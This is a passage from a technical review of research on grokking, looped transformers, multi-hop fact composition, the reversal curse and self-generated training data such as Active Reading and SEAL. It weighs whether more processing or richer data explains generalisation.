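Even so, weight decay often determines how long a network takes to generalise after fitting its training data. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analyses linear models in which some combinations of weights have no effect on the training predictions. The training error has no gradient along those combinations, so only weight decay can shrink them, and it does so slowly. The predicted delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, so halving the decay doubles the delay. The delays measured in modular addition followed the same scaling.

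### A late jump can happen without any reorganisation

Kim's result also shows that the shape of a learning curve is weak evidence that a model has reorganised its knowledge, because a linear model has no internal representation to reorganise. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found delayed generalisation in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without a neural network. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) concludes more generally that models with fixed features can generalise late without changing their representation, by adjusting only how much weight each feature gets.

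Networks can also learn a general rule without a delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Whether it occurs depends largely on the size of the weights at the start of training. The delay by itself is therefore weak evidence of reorganisation, and the case for reorganisation in modular addition depends on what Nanda and colleagues found inside the network.

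Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looked for a simpler internal sign that needs no knowledge of the algorithm. The measure groups problems by their answer and divides the distance between groups in the network's second-to-last layer by the spread within them. It uses only problems left out of training, so memorisation can't inflate it. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the ratio passed 2.5 times its baseline an average of 950 steps before accuracy on new problems reached 95%. The total size of the weights crossed its own threshold about 450 steps after accuracy reached 95%.

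This fits the idea that representations change before behaviour, but 95% is a late mark, so accuracy may already have been climbing during part of the lead. Golwala also sped up or slowed down the jump by changing the learning rate or weight decay when the ratio crossed its threshold. These changes affect training as a whole, so they don't show that the separation between groups caused the generalisation.

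### Can a network combine two facts that it learned separately?

Knowledge about the world consists mostly of separate facts, unlike an arithmetic table, where one rule covers a few thousand cases. A useful reorganisation would let a network combine these facts. A network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to answer when Barack's wife was born. This is a two-hop question, and Michelle is the *bridge* between the two facts. Language models can often answer such questions by writing out the intermediate step, but answering immediately, without that step, is a harder test.

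To test this, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts linking it to other entities, for 40,000 facts in total. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on many two-hop questions, which combine two facts, with their answers. These questions left out 5% of the facts, called *isolated* facts below. They then tested the network on new combinations of ordinary facts and on combinations of two isolated facts.

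The network's accuracy on the training material passed 99% after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of these combinations right. Its accuracy on combinations of isolated facts was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the first result by counting what each solution has to store. They trained this network on 7.2 two-hop examples for every ordinary fact, or 273,600 examples. A network that memorised everything would hold 313,600 items. One that looked up the two facts in turn would need at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. More two-hop examples per fact widen this gap, so the network should switch to looking up the facts sooner, and it did. At 18 examples per fact, it got 96.7% of the new combinations right before it had finished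 fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio constant made no difference, so the mix of the data mattered much more than the amount.

To find out what changed inside the network, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's output step to an intermediate layer to see which word it would predict from that layer. They also swapped activations between questions to test which activations affected the answer. The bridge was already readable in the fifth layer when the long wait began, but its effect on the answer grew during the wait. The network evidently formed the representation first and only later came to use it, so checking only whether the bridge was present would have missed most of the change.

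The same analysis explains the failure with isolated facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. These layers have separate weights, so a fact needed in the second hop has to be stored again in the upper layers. Training doesn't reward storing this second copy if the fact never appears in the second hop during training. The network therefore learned a general procedure, but it works only on facts stored in the layers that use them.

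This problem doesn't arise when the order of the two facts doesn't matter. In another task, the network learned attributes of entities and had to compare two entities, for example to decide who is older. It could look up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and after grokking it succeeded on isolated facts too. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left out some entities' attributes and gave only comparisons with other entities. The network reached 99.3% accuracy on comparisons that required several steps of deduction. It had also worked out most of the missing attribute values, although it was never trained to produce them. This is perhaps the study's best example of a network turning scattered evidence into a more usable form.

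Natural data rarely offer such favourable conditions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the threshold for two-hop grokking at about 5.4 two-hop examples per fact, while one widely used set of questions from Wikipedia has about 0.5. Abramov and colleagues raised the ratio to 6.25 by adding facts and examples. Their network then generalised to new combinations, but not to combinations of facts that had appeared in no two-hop training example. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found the same limit with biographies of invented people. One way of augmenting the training data raised accuracy on new two-hop questions from 2% to 71% for people who had appeared in other two-hop examples, but accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every condition for people who had not.

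### What richer examples can replace

The failure with isolated facts comes from each layer having its own weights. Transformers that share weights across layers can in principle use one copy of a fact for both hops, and Wang and colleagues saw some improvement with such a design. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used weight-sharing transformers to ask whether prolonged training gives a network anything that better data could not.

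Their artificial world again had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, 5% of them isolated, with 18 two-hop examples per ordinary fact. The network fitted its training data by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to produce the correct bridge for questions about isolated facts, but it could not yet answer them reliably. It then learned to get from the bridge to the answer, and its performance stabilised after about a million steps. So with shared weights, longer training on the same data eventually transferred the procedure to facts that had never occurred in a two-hop example.

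He and colleagues then trained another network with added two-hop examples. These paired each isolated fact that the test questions needed with an ordinary fact, keeping the isolated fact in the same hop, first or second, as in the test. None of the added examples combined two isolated facts, as the test questions did. Within 300,000 steps, the network answered those questions, and whenever it was right, the correct bridge appeared in its middle layers, as it had in the network trained for longer.

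He and colleagues compared how well the two networks transferred by finetuning each on 2,000 new facts, mixed with 8,000 old ones and the two-hop questions that the old ones could answer. The two networks performed equally well. When a question needed a new fact in the first hop and an old one in the second, they could often answer it immediately. When it needed the new fact in the second hop, they found the right bridge but not the answer. For that, they would have needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in combination.

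A person who understood the rule could apply it whichever fact was new. He and colleagues conclude that grokking does not give the network a general grasp of composition. They think the procedure exists early on for ordinary facts, and that long training gradually connects more of the stored facts to it.

They also trained a network that showed the learning curve of grokking without learning the procedure, by adding examples that used isolated facts only in the second hop. It eventually answered the original test questions about as well as the others, but the bridge did not appear in its middle layers. After finetuning, it could recall the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Two networks with similar scores on the original test thus differed in whether they could combine new facts with old ones, and this matched the difference in their middle layers.

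For this task, more processing and richer data look like substitutes. Richer examples gave the same transfer in less than a third of the steps, which weakens the claim that reprocessing does something that data cannot. But the network with plainer data also achieved the transfer, and variety in the examples of isolated facts can't explain how, so the results don't fully support the rival account either.

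Variety in the data and reorganisation in the network may even be two ways of getting the same facts combined. Every added example followed from two facts that the network already had, so the examples contained no new information about the artificial world. A program written by He and colleagues had combined the facts, which the other network had to do for itself. The researchers also helped the network given these examples by choosing the facts that the test would need, which ordinary training data would not do. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much training each approach takes than of whether variety or reorganisation is the source of transfer.

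The claim that the two networks reason in the same way rests mainly on the logit lens, which can detect the bridge but can't show that the answer depends on it. The finetuning results make the claim more plausible. He et al. restrict their conclusions to shared-weight networks, since ordinary transformers don't solve the isolated cases even after very long training. They also tried only a few ways of enriching the data, because each run can take more than a million steps.

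### Delayed generalisation while a model learns grammar

Language models usually see most of their training text once or a few times, rather than making thousands of passes over a small table. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for something like grokking in pretraining. They trained small models, with 35 to 130 million weights, on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

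Since pretraining has no separate set of test sentences, they made one. For each pair, they searched the training text for the shortest phrase that shows the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either version occurred word for word, and as unexposed otherwise. In the 60-million-weight models, the exposed pairs reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps before the unexposed ones, depending on the grammatical construction and the run. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag.

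Two internal measures changed as well. The *code length* of a phrase is the number of bits that the model would need to encode it,

L = −Σ log₂ p(next word | words so far),

which is its total surprise at the words. For most constructions, the code length of the unexposed phrases fell mainly during the lag and changed little afterwards. That fits the learning of a pattern, but a model's surprise falls whenever it predicts better, so the measure says little about how the model stores the pattern.

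The other measure comes closer to the model's internal format. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues subtracted the activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one, then asked how many directions these differences occupied. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the spread that lie along each direction, the *effective rank* is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. The rank fluctuated during the lag, then rose and stayed higher than at the start. This is nearly the reverse of modular addition, where the network ended up relying on a few frequencies. Generalisation evidently doesn't always come with a more compact representation.

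New text arrives at every step, so this does not test longer training on the same data, and the unexposed pairs may have needed more examples of the same construction with other words. Phrases that occur in web text also tend to contain more common words, which the model learns earlier, and a random split does not control for this. Muckatira and colleagues chose constructions that improved at a measurable pace within the 2,000 steps, and they dropped one of the six that qualified because it showed no lag. Their finding is a plausible counterpart of grokking in pretraining, but new data could account for all of it.

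### Removing selected knowledge

Besides improving answers to new questions, reorganising knowledge could make it easier to remove one thing a network has learned without damaging the rest, if the network now keeps different things apart. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove specific data from a trained model, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the data.

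*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) compared two checkpoints from the same training runs on a standard set of small images in ten classes: the best one from before the late jump in accuracy, and one from after it, typically around step 500,000. Five existing unlearning methods were applied to 15–50% of the images in two of the classes. The later checkpoints forgot more of these images, lost less accuracy on the others and gave more consistent results. With one method and a simple network, for example, accuracy on the images to be forgotten ended at 3.7% for the later checkpoint and 25.1% for the earlier one. Updates that removed the selected images also interfered less with the later network's knowledge of the rest, which suggests that it had separated the two sets better.

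Both checkpoints learned from the same images, so extra data cannot explain the difference. Among the larger networks, the later checkpoint classified all of the retained images correctly before unlearning, compared with 79% for the earlier one, which explains part of its lead on those images afterwards. Its higher starting accuracy cannot explain why it forgot better, because it also began with perfect accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget.

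An accuracy of 3.7% may be too low a goal, though. A network trained without these images would still have seen many others from the same two classes, so it should recognise most of the excluded images. By Liang and Li's own definition, a network that gets nearly all of them wrong has not returned to the state it would have been in without them. Their results are stronger evidence that a later checkpoint is easier to change selectively than that it forgets as intended. This may also not require long training, since they got some of the same benefits, without full grokking, from a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

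## Does repeated processing inside a network help it use what it has stored?

Longer training changes a network's weights, but a network can also do more processing when it answers, with its weights unchanged. A *looped model* does this by running the same layers several times before answering. Extra loops add computation without adding weights or training data, so looped models are a fairly direct test of whether processing alone makes stored knowledge more usable.

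### Running the same layers again

Where an ordinary transformer runs its stack of layers once, a looped model sends the output of a block of layers back into the same block. If h(t) is the model's state after t loops (its activations for all the words so far) and f is the computation that the block performs, then

h(t+1) = f(h(t)).

The model converts the words into a starting state h(0), applies f several times and converts the last state into a prediction of the next word. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models, called Ouro, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller one has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and runs those layers four times, so it is as deep as an ordinary model with 96 layers.

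Ouro receives its input only at the start. Two other looped language models, Huginn and Parcae, feed the input x back in at every loop. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) writes this in the more general form h(t+1) = f(h(t), x).

### The same storage, but better use of it

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more. They generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer chosen at random so that a model could only memorise them. They trained small models, with 1 to 40 million weights, on each biography 1,000 times, then estimated how many bits each model had stored from the probability it gave the correct details.

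Models that ran their layers once and models that ran them four times both stored about 2 bits per weight. One person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, so the details of half a million people take up about 24 million bits. Storing them requires about 12 million weights, however many times the model runs its layers.

The second task, called Mano, requires the model to know few facts but apply them many times. Each problem is a string of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23, with every operation written before the two things it combines. For example, "+ × 7 5 4" means 7 × 5 + 4. The product is 35, which is 12 modulo 23, and adding 4 gives 16. The model must answer without writing down intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues trained models on problems with up to 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on the longest ones.

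| Layers × loops | Layers run per answer | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 2 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 × 6 | 12 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping always helped when the models compared had the same number of layers, and therefore the same number of weights. But the looped model in each pair also did more computation. The 12-layer model controls for this because it runs as many layers per answer as the looped models do. The looped models with two and three layers still beat it, by a wide margin on the longest problems, although it has four to six times as many layers of weights. The six-layer model looped twice did not beat it overall. It scored about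 the same on the shortest and longest problems and worse on those in between.

The 12-layer model could in principle imitate a looped one by repeating the same weights in its layers, so it must have failed to find that solution in training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared weights restrict the search to procedures that repeat, which suits this task. A looped model can also use one copy of the arithmetic tables at every step, so it avoids the need for duplicate copies, which limited ordinary transformers in the two-hop experiments. The exact gaps in the table are uncertain because each figure is the best of three runs.

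Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage on questions that chain three facts, such as who is the teacher of the instructor of someone's friend. With the same number of training steps, a six-layer model could learn the task from fewer distinct questions when it looped more. The comparison at equal computation is less convincing here. A 24-layer model did worse than the six-layer model looped four times, but with 120,000 training questions it did not clearly beat even the six-layer model without loops. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the 24-layer model's poor result was due to chance or poor tuning.

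The Ouro paper also gives a mathematical reason why reusing layers could help. Suppose the weights store one-way links between people, and the question is whether a chain of links leads from one person to another. In a simplified looped transformer, the first loop covers single links, and each later loop can double the length of the paths covered by joining those already found. Four loops are enough for paths of up to eight links. In general, if the longest chain needed has D links, 1 + log₂ D loops are enough, rounding up. The proof assumes that every position in the text can use information from every other position, and it replaces the usual normalisation with a yes-or-no threshold. It therefore shows what looping could achieve but does not explain Ouro's results.

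The evidence from Ouro itself is mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Zhu and colleagues found that going from one loop to four raised its accuracy in elementary mathematics from 31% to 79%, but in "global facts" only from 36% to 39%. They conclude that loops mainly help with reasoning. Yet accuracy also rose from 39% to 80% in high-school government and politics, and only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. Part of the gain may also come from letting the model finish its work, since it has learned to spread that work over four loops.

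In separate experiments on web text, ordinary models as deep as the unrolled looped models scored higher on average across six benchmarks. With four loops, the ordinary models led by 3.9 percentage points at the smallest size and 2.5 at the largest. They also had several times as many weights, which probably matters more when a task requires many facts.

*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes another way to reuse stored knowledge, in which all layers repeatedly query one shared memory. One such model used 62.6% as much training data as an ordinary transformer to reach the same MMLU score. The developers suspect that ordinary transformers waste space by storing the same fact in several layers, but they have not established what causes the gain. Their design also differs from an ordinary transformer in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of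 looping.

### When a stored fact becomes readable

If looping adds no facts, it might still affect when the model can use them. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small looped models on the same kind of biographies and measured what a reader could recover after each loop. Their measure is an estimate of usable information:

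M(t) = log₂ K − average surprise after t loops,

where K is the number of possible values. For a birthplace drawn from 200 cities, log₂ K is 7.64 bits. A reader that always gives the right city a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, so it scores 6.64. A uniform guess scores 0, and confident mistakes score below 0.

Massoli and colleagues read facts out of the model with a *tuned lens*, a linear map that they fitted separately for each loop and placed before the model's own output step. They fitted it on 60% of the people and tested it on another 35%, who were in the model's training data but not the lens's. For the remaining 5%, who were in neither, the lens did worse than guessing, so the facts it read must have come from the model, not the lens.

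All the models ended with nearly the same amount of readable information, averaging 8.93 of a possible 9.32 bits per detail. The table shows how many loops they needed to reach 95% of their final score.

| People in the biographies | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

Facts took longer to become readable when the model had more of them to store. But models with eight loops took almost twice as many loops as models with four to recover the same facts, which suggests that they spread the computation over the loops available.

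Another experiment supports this. Training scored the models above only on their answer after the last loop. Massoli and colleagues trained eight more models that were scored on their answer after every loop, and gave each loop its own normalisation before the output step. In all eight, nearly all the information was readable after one loop. Recalling a single fact therefore doesn't require several loops, and the delay came from a training method that didn't reward producing the fact sooner.

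The format of the state still changed from loop to loop in the original models. Massoli and colleagues measured how much of the variation between states depended on which person the question was about, and how much on the correct answer, after subtracting what random groupings would produce. The person's share fell from just over 0.8 after the first loop to between 0.66 and 0.76 after the last. The answer's share rose, reaching about 0.16 with 20,000 people but only 0.05 with 100,000. For people the model had never seen, the person's share was about the same, but the answer's share stayed close to zero. The loops were therefore recoding a name into a stored fact about that person, although the state still depended mostly on the name.

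### Testing whether later loops use the result

Massoli and colleagues tested whether looped models use the facts that become readable. They took a model that Harsh Kohli and colleagues had trained to follow chains of up to 13 stored facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has six loops to find the entity at the end of the chain. As the loops proceed, probes can read the intermediate entities in order.

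Massoli and colleagues then intervened on chains of ten facts. They took two questions with different starting entities but the same remaining relations, and copied part of the state from one to the other. They copied it at one word position, and only along the directions that the probe used to tell entities apart, about a quarter of all directions. After copying at the start of loops 2 to 5, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79–97% of cases. Equally large changes along random directions did so in only 10–21%.

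They also copied states from questions that had reached the same entity through different relations, and the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. Later loops evidently used the entity in much the same way however the model had reached it. This meets an important part of the causal test, though only in one model with artificial facts.

### Where the loops lead

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied what happens to the state when the loops continue. It may approach a *fixed point*, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. A model with one number as its state shows how this works:

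h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x.

If x is 3 and the state starts at 0, it becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. It would stay at 6, because half of 6 plus 3 is 6. It approaches 6 from any other starting state too. If the model did not keep adding x, the state would shrink toward 0 for every input and lose all information about the question. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.5, the state would keep growing by 3 at every loop.

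Blayney and colleagues ran four trained models for 128 loops and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to loop all receive the input again at every loop, and their states settled quickly. The state of Ouro, which doesn't receive the input again, kept drifting. In randomly initialised models, feeding the input back in made most designs stable, but not Ouro's, because its way of normalising activations also caused instability.

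When a model is at a fixed point, each layer still changes the state, but the block as a whole returns it to where it began, so the model goes through the same cycle at every loop. Blayney and colleagues found that these cycles contain stages known from ordinary language models. Typically, some layers mix information between words, the middle layers hold content in a form that probes read well, and the last layers prepare the next word. Ouro, although trained as a looped model from the start, spread the mixing over its layers much as ordinary Llama models do, and repeated this pattern at every loop. The converted Llama repeated the middle stages of the original. Huginn's mixing did not resemble that of any ordinary model they examined.

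### The costs of looping

These scores from Zhu and colleagues show that extra loops help Ouro only up to about the number it was trained with. The "reasoning" model was trained further on worked solutions. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4-billion base model | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
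| OlympiadBench, 2.6-billion reasoning model | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, 2.6-billion reasoning model | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

Blayney and colleagues tested whether instability causes this decline by training small models that differed mainly in the multiplier applied to the state carried from one loop to the next. Models with a multiplier of 1 predicted text worse when they ran for more than the maximum of 16 loops used in training, and the stages within each loop drifted. With a multiplier of 0.25, prediction quality and the stages both remained steady up to 128 loops. Stability prevents the decline, but a model that has settled gains nothing from another loop. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or limits reasoning.

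There is a similar limit with longer chains of facts. Massoli and colleagues found that models trained with exactly six loops could follow chains of up to 15 facts when given a seventh loop, but further loops did not extend this. Models trained with a varying number of loops could follow chains of 25 facts after ten loops, but their training had already included chains of 19 or 22, so the extra loops took them only a little beyond the lengths seen in training.

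Looped models are also hard to train. The usual method keeps the activations of every loop in memory to calculate weight updates, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but the loss spiked repeatedly, so they cut the number to four. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite a looped model that took about as much computation to train as an ordinary model ten times larger.

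Comparing models by number of weights does not account for this extra computation. Zhu and colleagues report that the Ouro model with 1.4 billion weights performs about as well as ordinary models with 4 billion. But Ouro's four passes through its layers require more computation per word than one pass through a 4-billion-weight model. The ordinary models also learned from different data, so the effect of looping itself cannot be determined from this comparison.

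### Recoding or just extra depth?

Every layer of an ordinary network recodes its input, and a looped model is equivalent to a deeper network whose layers share weights. A looped model therefore recodes through its extra depth, so the explanations based on depth and on recoding are compatible. The repeated stages that Blayney and colleagues found suggest that each loop does the kind of work an ordinary network does in one pass.

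But depth alone does not explain all the results. On Mano, the 12-layer model was as deep as the looped models but did much worse than two of them on the longest problems. Sharing weights also requires the block's output to be in a format that the same block can use as input. To follow a chain of facts, the block has to turn the answer to one step into the starting point of the next. Massoli and colleagues cite work by Hengyu Fu and others in which this failed because the intermediate entity, though a probe could read it, was not in the format the next loop needed.

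So looped models do re-represent what they know in the general sense, and this helps them answer questions that were not in their training.

### Recoding for one answer or for good

In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, a child who has redescribed a skill keeps the new representation and can use it the next day in a different task. Answering a question doesn't change a looped model's weights. The model can use its earlier states while it continues the same text, but if someone asks the question again in a new conversation, it has to repeat all the loops. The loops also run whether or not the model has mastered the material, whereas redescription is supposed to follow mastery.

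The block learns to recode through changes to its weights during training, but learning how to recode is different from keeping the results.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad describe something closer to a lasting change. In their *Attractor Models*, an ordinary transformer makes a first guess at the output, and a usually smaller looped module refines the guess until it stops changing. During training, the first guess moved closer to the refined one, and the module needed fewer steps. After training, the model could answer without the module with little loss of performance. They call this *equilibrium internalization*. Training had apparently changed the transformer's weights so that it could do work once done in the loop.

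The transformer was also learning from new text, so it may simply have become better at predicting words. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one copy of the transformer to reproduce the refined guesses for text it had already seen, and give a second copy the same amount of ordinary training on that text. If only the first copy then succeeded at new tasks without the loop, this would be good evidence that a temporary recoding had become a lasting one.

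## Does a model learn more from fixed data by rewriting it?

A looped model recodes what it knows to produce one answer, then loses the result. It could keep the result by writing down what it infers from a text and training on what it wrote, much as students learn by explaining material to themselves. If it then answers more questions correctly, the improvement may come from reprocessing the same data or from having, in effect, received more data.

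### Facts that answer only some questions

A language model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son" often can't work out that Y is X's parent. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the *reversal curse*. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues point out in *Latent learning* (2025) that models make the same inference easily when the original sentence is in the prompt. So they can reverse such facts, but often not ones stored only in their weights.

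Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a related failure with biographies of invented people. Models that had seen each person's details in only one wording stored them but could not use them to answer questions, while models trained on varied wordings could. A likely reason is that when a birth date always follows the same sentence, a model can retrieve the date from that sentence alone. When the wording varies, the person's name is the only reliable cue, and a question will also contain the name.

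This is some of the best evidence for the rival account, in which varied data explain transfer. But the new wordings, like the two-hop examples that He and colleagues added, contained no new facts. The result is therefore also evidence that recoding helps, although researchers did the recoding in both cases.

### What a model can use in its prompt but not from its weights

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem, which they name after *latent learning*, in which an animal learns something that has no use in its current task but may have one later. In experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were hungry or thirsty later, they hurried to the right places.

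To test whether neural networks do this, the researchers trained transformers and navigating agents from scratch on four kinds of task. One used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's definition, and others showed messages in code. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a coded message. The researchers then tested whether the model could encode messages made up only of those symbols. It could recite the definition from memory and encode the symbols when the definition was in the prompt, but its encoding accuracy was close to zero without the definition there.

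The second task consisted of 20,000 facts about invented entities. Training included the reversed form of 19,800 of them, but the model still failed on the other 200. With so many examples of reversal, it is very unlikely that the model lacked the general idea.

In the third task, the facts appeared in more natural text, and the model did fairly well when it could guess from association, for example that an eagle probably has wings because other birds do. Accuracy fell when the researchers weakened these cues. The fourth task used mazes with 20 objects each. Agents practised finding 15 of the objects and then had to find the other five, which they had only passed on the way.

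Lampinen and colleagues then added *oracle retrieval*. During both training and testing, a program put at least one relevant earlier document into the model's context, usually along with some irrelevant ones. This solved the codebook and reversal tests. It also helped in the mazes, though agents still found the five objects much less often than the ones they had practised finding. It helped only a little with the natural text. Irrelevant documents alone gave no substantial benefit, and neither did larger training batches.

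Retrieval also depended on training the model to use information in its prompt. When no training document contained both a fact and its reversal, retrieval raised accuracy on the held-out reversals to only about 12%.

The same fact can therefore be explicit in the prompt and implicit in the weights, because the processes that reverse or combine facts work on what is in the prompt. Retrieval puts the relevant document there without recoding anything in the weights, but finding the right document is the hard part, and here an oracle does it. The alternative is to draw the inferences during training and store them. Lampinen and colleagues note that this avoids the search later but requires guessing which inferences will be useful.

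### Study material that a model writes for itself

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, linking it to related facts, drawing analogies or testing itself. It then applies each strategy to the document to produce training text. In a task-specific version, the prompt also describes the kind of test the model will take.

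Lin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model in this way and tested it without access to the documents. The tests were SimpleWikiQA, which has 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, which has questions about companies' financial filings. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
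| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the source document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model did about as well from memory as the untrained model did with the document in its prompt. On FinanceBench, the trained model did much worse than the untrained model with the document, which Lin and colleagues attribute to questions that need reasoning as well as recall. This shortfall resembles the gap that Lampinen and colleagues found between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights.

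Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the question-and-answer text contained the answers most often, but led to lower accuracy than Active Reading. This is evidence against the simplest version of the rival account, that Active Reading did better because it happened to produce more of the test answers. Text from Active Reading had less repeated phrasing than the other kinds, and accuracy generally rose with variety. But the methods also differed in what they asked the model to write, so variety may not be the only cause.

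The method became harder to apply to larger collections. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. A much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary pretraining text restored it, though they could not explain why. They eventually rewrote 6 million articles into a trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The resulting model answered 23.5% of questions on SimpleQA, the broader test from which SimpleWikiQA comes, compared with 7.3% before. A Llama model with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%. However, the training run used a lot of computation, covering 8 trillion tokens.

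### Rewarding the rewrites that help

Active Reading gives the model no feedback on which of its study strategies work. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) adds this feedback with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. In the paper's method, SEAL, the model writes several lists of the implications of a Wikipedia passage. SEAL trains a separate copy of the model on each list, then tests each copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The model then learns to write lists like the one whose copy scored highest.

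Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with 50 passages, then compared the resulting text with other training material. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after it learned one passage at a time or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
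| Passage and the model's own implications after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, though the model could easily have answered the questions with the passage in its prompt. Training on implications the model wrote itself helped even before reward training, and with 200 passages it helped slightly more than training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The reward adds outside information because it depends on questions and answers that people wrote. The model can't learn the facts in new passages from those answers, but it can learn what kind of detail questions are likely to cover.

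Some of the gains faded as the model learned one passage after another and gradually forgot the earlier ones. Computing the reward is also slow, because testing a single list means training and questioning a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

In SEAL, a person still writes the template, the instruction to generate implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write its own templates and choose some of the training settings. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the best and worst templates so far, which initially held four of SEAL's templates. The table shows accuracy on 200 passages not used in reward training. Round 0 is the model before any reward training.

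| Round | SEAL's "Rewrite" | SEAL's "Implications" | Own templates | Own templates with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 46.9% | 26.3% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 23.9% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 27.9% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 40.7% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

None of the model's templates displaced the two best templates the researchers had put in the archive. The search also narrowed quickly. With the archive, nearly all the templates became instructions to paraphrase in a few formats and then give implications, roughly a mixture of the researchers' two best. Without it, the templates converged on metaphors and paradoxes, which seem to preserve few of the facts needed to answer the questions.

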